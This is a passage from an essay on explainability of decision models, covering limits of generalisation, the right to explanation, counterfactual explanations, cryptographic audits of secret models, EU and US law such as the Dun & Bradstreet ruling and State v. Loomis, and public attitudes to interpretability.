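The more of a program's output a user can check, the less she has to depend on transfer. If a program produces a school timetable, anyone can check the timetable for clashes before using it. They don't have to trust that the program's skill extends to their school, or understand how the program works.

A lender that wants to predict defaults on thirty-year mortgages but has only ten years of records can test its model's predictions only for the first ten years. It has to assume that whatever makes them accurate will continue to hold for the next twenty. Developers face the same problem if their model predicts what an expert would conclude after ten weeks of thought, but they can check only conclusions that took two weeks or less. In both cases, success on the predictions they can test is some evidence about the rest, because the two sets are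 alike.

Sometimes even that likeness is missing. Suppose someone takes a model that accurately predicts what people will buy and uses it to decide what would be good for them. Such a model might treat a smoker's purchases as a sign of what he values, or as a result of addiction. Both versions could predict his purchases equally well, so testing those predictions would not show which one to use.

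Anyone who relies on transfer therefore needs a reason to expect that the model will be right in untested cases. The usual reason is that the new case resembles cases where the model has succeeded, but whether it does depends on which differences affect the model. In the credit example, self-employed applicants may have much in common with salaried ones, yet the fine-tuned model mishandled the difference between them. A person who could read the model's formula would see the error at once.

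A developer might have reason to trust a model in new situations without reading it, because they know what the pretraining data contained or have tested the model under many different shifts. People also trust each other's judgement in new situations without examining anyone's brain, but they have long experience of how other people generalise and much less of how models do. Barez and colleagues say that developers do not fully understand how their networks will behave in unfamiliar situations. Testing under more shifts can reduce this ignorance, but only for the kinds of shift that somebody has thought to include.

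### What transfer could replace

Better transfer could make an explanation unnecessary if its only purpose is to catch failures in new settings. If a classifier recognises wolves equally well in snow, in forests and in zoos, few people will need a map of the pixels it used.

The pneumonia case shows that transfer learning would not remove every failure. If new hospitals also treat patients with asthma aggressively, a model could transfer to them perfectly and still be dangerous as a guide to who needs treatment. Training on broader data from such hospitals would only strengthen the link the model learned between asthma and a lower risk of death.

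Transfer learning also would not help a scientist who wants to learn something new about proteins from a model. A lender may owe a rejected applicant an explanation, even if the model works well for everyone else.

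## Whether public accountability requires transparent models

Suppose a welfare office had a model that predicted perfectly, in every region and year, which claimants would find work within six months, and the office stopped those claimants' benefits early. The model would be accurate and robust, but a claimant could still object that being employable is no reason to leave her without money for six months. To make this objection, she would need to know why the office had stopped her benefits.

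The argument that public decisions need transparent models starts from her position:

1. Those who hold power over people owe them reasons that they can contest.
2. A decision made with a model has such reasons only if someone can state the basis of the decision.
3. Public decisions therefore require transparent models.

Perfect robustness would not satisfy the first premise, because it guarantees that the predictions are right, while the claimant disputes whether they should decide her case. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that nobody can state the basis of a decision unless the model is transparent. Whether that is true depends on what "basis" means.

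### Why institutions owe people reasons

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares teachers in Washington, D.C., to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and dies without ever learning the charge against him. In 2009, the city introduced a complex, proprietary model to rate its teachers. It used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss, and teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs.

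Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to influence the rules that institutions apply to them, plan their lives around those rules and get mistakes corrected. For this interest to support a right, it must be important and under threat, the right must protect it better than the alternatives, and the burden the right imposes must be tolerable. She limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, which can include private lenders as well as courts and welfare offices.

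She thinks such institutions owe people two kinds of explanation, neither of which has to describe the model's calculations. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it. For example, a job applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score cannot contest this effectively until she knows that the employer uses the score to judge trustworthiness. The score may be a poor guide to that. A causal explanation tells people what generally leads to the outcome the institution wants, such as repaying a loan, so that they can plan.

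Knowing the general rule a program follows can be useful, as an Australian program that looked for overpaid welfare benefits shows. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights. A seasonal worker who earned $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13 would be treated as earning $1,000 in every fortnight, so the benefits she received while out of work could be wrongly classed as overpaid. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without a detailed account of their own cases.

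That rule was simple enough to state in full, but for complicated models Vredenburgh accepts simplified descriptions, although she recognises that these can give people a false sense of understanding. She argues that when an institution makes high-stakes decisions about harms or entitlements, the right to explanation forbids opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to meet the rules. When it distributes benefits, such as jobs, more abstract explanations may be enough. So even this strong account of the right requires a transparent model only for some decisions.

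A true explanation may also fail to satisfy the person who gets it. A bank might defend refusing a loan by citing the past success of its machine learning method, and the applicant might doubt that this justifies the refusal. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) defines accountability as an obligation to justify one's conduct to someone, and possibly face a sanction if that person finds the justification inadequate. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the applicant's always do, anyone can block even the fairest system. Binns's solution is public reason, the idea from political philosophy that people who impose rules on others must justify them by principles that all reasonable people could accept.

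By this standard, showing that a rule predicts well may not be enough to justify it. Binns mentions online lenders who assess applicants by how fast they scroll through a website or whether they use capital letters correctly. Reasonable people can disagree about whether such correlations justify refusing a loan. Making the model readable would not resolve that disagreement, since a decision tree with one question about capital letters would be transparent and just as objectionable.

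Binns thinks that if an institution can say only that a neural network produced the decision, we may conclude that its justification fails by default. But he suspects that people overestimate the problem of opacity. Particular outputs of a black box can be explained, and a system's purpose can matter more than how it achieves it. The philosopher Seth Lazar is more worried. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, he argues that the public must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, and that opaque systems may make this impossible.

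Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations people want for moral reasons, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Outcomes can show that a lender turns away too many good borrowers, or more from one group than from another. But an applicant can't learn from them whether the lender misread her payslip, so she would still lack a way to contest her refusal.

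### Disclosing, explaining and justifying

An institution can disclose its model, explain one decision or justify its policy. Suppose a lender uses a decision tree that approves anyone with a steady income, a guarantor or savings. It could disclose the model by publishing the tree, and explain a refusal by telling the applicant that she had none of the three. To justify the policy, it would have to defend its criteria, perhaps by showing that people who meet none of them seldom repay and arguing that this is a fair ground for refusal.

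The lender could do any one of these without the others. It could give an applicant the whole tree without explaining why a guarantor should count as much as savings. It could keep the tree secret and still tell her truthfully that savings would have been enough. Or it could publish its error rates and defend its choice of features without discussing her case.

In the second premise, "the basis of the decision" could mean the calculation, the facts that made a difference or the policy behind the decision. Institutions need a transparent model only to state the calculation in full. An applicant who suspects an error in her file mainly needs to know which facts made a difference, while someone who finds the policy unfair needs to hear the reasons for it. If institutions can give both explanations while using a black box, the argument does not establish its conclusion.

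### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another decision. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because she earned £30,000 and would have approved it if she had earned £45,000.

In the lender's tree, an applicant with none of the three assets could get three such explanations, each changing one answer, such as "If you had had savings, we would have approved you." For an approved applicant with a steady income and savings but no guarantor, the explanation has to change two answers, because the lender would have declined her only if she had lacked both assets. A neural network that made the same predictions as the tree would have the same counterfactuals.

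A counterfactual gives less information than a minimal sufficient reason. Any one of the three assets the first applicant lacks would have led to approval, so the minimal sufficient reason for refusing her includes the absence of all three. Each counterfactual includes only one, so she learns one way to get a loan but not the whole rule.

For a more complicated model, Wachter and colleagues keep the model f fixed and search for an altered case x′ that minimises

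λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between x′ and the person's actual data x. They increase λ until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much that feature varies between people. Dividing by it makes a change in income comparable with a change in the number of late payments. This distance also favours explanations that change only a few features, which are easier to understand.

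The lender's linear model from earlier, which adds 0.5 points for each $10,000 of income and subtracts 0.8 for each late payment, gave an applicant with three late payments a score of 1.6. If approval takes 2.4 points, she needed one fewer late payment or $16,000 more income. If the deviation is 1 for late payments and $10,000 for income, the distances for these changes are 1 and 1.6, so the explanation mentions late payments. If the deviation for income were $20,000, its distance would fall to 0.8 and the explanation would mention income instead.

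The choice of distance measure can therefore determine which explanation the applicant receives, even though the model stays the same. A lender might choose the measure that gives the least embarrassing explanation. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which would make this harder.

They tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam (LSAT) scores and race. For each of five students, they searched for changes that would have led to an average prediction. The explanations for the two black students changed their race as well as their exam score, as in "If your LSAT was 33.5, and you were 'white'". This showed that race affected those predictions without anyone having to interpret the network's weights.

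The explanations for the other three students came from the same network but changed only the exam score. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. The search can also produce impossible values, such as a grade average of −1.6 in one explanation that used a less suitable distance measure.

Counterfactuals are post-hoc explanations, but they avoid Rudin's objection that such explanations may misdescribe the black box, because a court can test one by running the model on the altered case. They are less reliable as advice, because changing one fact may change others. For example, an applicant who takes a better-paid job may lose points for having just started it. The lender may also have retrained its model by the time she applies again.

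Counterfactual explanations also do not justify the policy behind a decision. An applicant might learn that the lender would have approved her if she had kept the same phone number for five years. This gives her something definite to contest, but the lender still has to explain why keeping a phone number should matter.

### Auditing a model that stays secret

A counterfactual does not assure an applicant that the lender applied the same model to everyone. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing the model does not assure her of this either, because she cannot tell whether the lender used the published version in her case. They say that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. With machine learning, the source code may reveal only how the model was trained, not the rule it learned from the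 data.

They describe a way to check that a lender applies its model consistently while the model stays secret. It uses cryptographic commitments, which are like sealed envelopes. The lender publishes a short code computed from a file. The code reveals nothing about the file, but with a key anyone can later confirm that the file has not changed. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before it knows who will apply, the lender publishes a commitment to its model.
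2. For each applicant, it publishes commitments to her data and to its decision.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model gives the committed decision for the committed data without revealing any of them.
4. If an applicant challenges the decision, a court can order the lender to open the commitments and check that the contents match.

Anyone can then verify that the lender used the same model for everyone and did not change it to exclude a particular person. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity, and acknowledge that it does not make the rule good. A lender could, for example, commit in advance to refusing everyone from one part of a city, and then prove that it had made no exceptions.

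An auditor can look for that kind of unfairness in the decisions themselves. Vredenburgh describes a rule of thumb that American regulators use for hiring. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female ones, the women's rate is 70% of the men's. This is below the 80% threshold, so it counts as evidence of discrimination, and the employer may have to justify its procedure. To apply the rule, the auditor needs to know only who applied and who got the job.

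Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. For example, a model trained on the records of landlords who turned away tenants of one religion may repeat their prejudice even though it applies the same rule to every application. Comparing outcomes might reveal this problem when a proof of procedural regularity would not.

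Kroll and colleagues are wary of audits that only vary a system's inputs and observe its outputs. Such tests are the least powerful method available for checking software, and an auditor may see that two groups get different results without learning why. An auditor who can read the model has a better chance of finding the cause. This is a good reason to prefer transparent models, but only the auditor needs to see them.

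Audits also do little for a person who doesn't know that she has grounds for complaint. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people with the same information would probably not have known that they could complain, so Vredenburgh concludes that evidence of unfairness cannot replace an explanation.

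### Opaque officials, gamed rules and expert readers

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people expect more transparency from models than human officials can provide. People who judge whether a borrower will repay or a prisoner will reoffend rely heavily on hunches. They may be mistaken about their own motives, and can easily invent a respectable reason afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues still support a right to explanation, but they object to demands for an account of a model's internal structure. They would prefer the sort of reasons people give one another, usually a few sentences about the most important factor.

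In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill divides the double standard argument into two premises and rejects it. The first premise is that opaque models are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want the models to be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true, since the opacity of officials could be a reason to demand more transparency from them too.

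Officials and models also differ in ways that support a stricter standard for models. A person can appeal to another official, who may have different hunches, whereas the same model will usually give the same answer to the same facts. A fault in a widely used model can affect applicants across a country, while one official's prejudice affects the cases she handles. Models can also meet a stricter standard more easily, because anyone with access can rerun a model on altered facts, which is impossible with a judge's mind.

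Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend higher standards for algorithms than for humans in two kinds of situation. *Explanation and agency* (2022) argues that people have a general moral right to an explanation of choices that significantly affect them and that they don't understand, so the same standard should apply to humans and algorithms. Under both views, the opacity of officials' decisions doesn't excuse an institution from explaining what its model did.

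Another objection is that people can game a published rule. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that looks for signs of fraud in tax returns. If it published the signs, tax cheats would avoid them. This is a good argument against publishing some models, but the authority could still use a transparent one, such as a short list of rules, and show it only to courts and auditors. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* (de Laat, 2018) recommends roughly this arrangement, with full transparency for oversight bodies but normally not for the public.

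Some gaming is harmless. A borrower who improves her score by paying her bills on time has become a better borrower, unlike one who asks for a higher credit limit to improve her debt ratio. Vredenburgh suggests that causal explanations can reduce harmful gaming, because they direct people towards what causes repayment rather than towards the proxies a model uses. But an applicant who never learns about the proxies can't argue that they are unfair.

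A model that experts can read may still be unreadable to most other people. Nearly a quarter of the online participants in Slack's experiment misread a decision tree, and few loan applicants could understand an additive model with 46 curves. Vredenburgh proposes giving people free access to experts and advocates. When Indiana tried automating welfare decisions, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing. An adviser who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single claimant could.

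Most people cannot read statutes easily either, but a lawyer can read them on a client's behalf. An expert adviser could likewise use a transparent model to find mistakes that an explanation of a single decision would not reveal. The advice would cost money, so this answer works best where the stakes are high, as in welfare and criminal sentencing.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR did not create a binding right to explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does create such a right.

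A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold the rest. According to the Vienna court handling her case, the information she did receive suggested that she was creditworthy. A court-appointed expert thought she should get the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check what she was given.

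The Court of Justice ruled instead that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The agency has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the woman can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation is meant to enable her to contest the decision, and the agency must provide it even if the calculation is complex. The Court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

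According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that claims information is a trade secret has to show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much of it the person may see.

A lender can apparently comply with this ruling while using a black box, as long as it explains its decisions truthfully. But the requirement to describe the principles "actually applied" could rule out some post-hoc explanations. If a simple approximation gives a different result from the model for an applicant, it can hardly describe how the lender reached its decision about her.

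Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), also covers decisions that people make based on a model's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring. The organisation that uses the system has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but the article does not require it to disclose the model.

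The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reports that the amendments of July 2026 did not change it. The amendments did postpone the rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The European Commission's original proposal, which William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) reproduces, deferred only the three sections of Chapter III that classify systems as high-risk and set out the resulting duties. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, so people may find it hard to use before the classification rules apply.

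American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and Vredenburgh notes that the law requires them to tell consumers the "principal reasons" for adverse decisions. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, does not let a lender say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But the official commentary lets a lender give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. She learns which facts mattered but not what would have been enough for approval, so she may get less useful information than the European court suggested.

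Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had consulted COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool whose developer kept secret how it weighed its inputs. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and public records behind his score and that the judge had other grounds for it. The court also required warnings about the limitations of such scores, including the secrecy, and ruled that judges must not treat a score as the deciding factor.

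This makes the judge accountable for the sentence without requiring anyone to explain the model. It protects defendants only if judges can tell how much weight to give a score. If a judge counts earlier offences twice because she cannot see how COMPAS weighs them, her stated reasons will not reveal the double counting.

### What the public wants

Most people like the idea of interpretable AI but would not give up much accuracy for it. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. People valued interpretability at every level of accuracy and autonomy described to them, and considered it more important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. When they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they prioritized accuracy, particularly under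 those same conditions.

A survey that asks only whether AI should be explainable will therefore exaggerate how much people would give up for it. But the trade-off with accuracy is sometimes small or absent. An additive model may lose little or no accuracy on some data, and an institution can give counterfactual explanations for a black box without changing its predictions.

These preferences also do not settle what institutions owe individuals. Most applicants benefit if a lender uses the more accurate model, and may reasonably prefer it. But an applicant whom the lender wrongly refuses still needs a way to challenge the mistake.

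People seem to be less troubled by opaque decisions when a person makes them. Young (2022) summarises research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who note that judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision. The researchers think people mind this less than opaque models because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. If so, some of the demand for transparent models comes from people overestimating how well they understand officials. Someone who recognised this mistake might demand less transparency from models, or might ask officials for better reasons.
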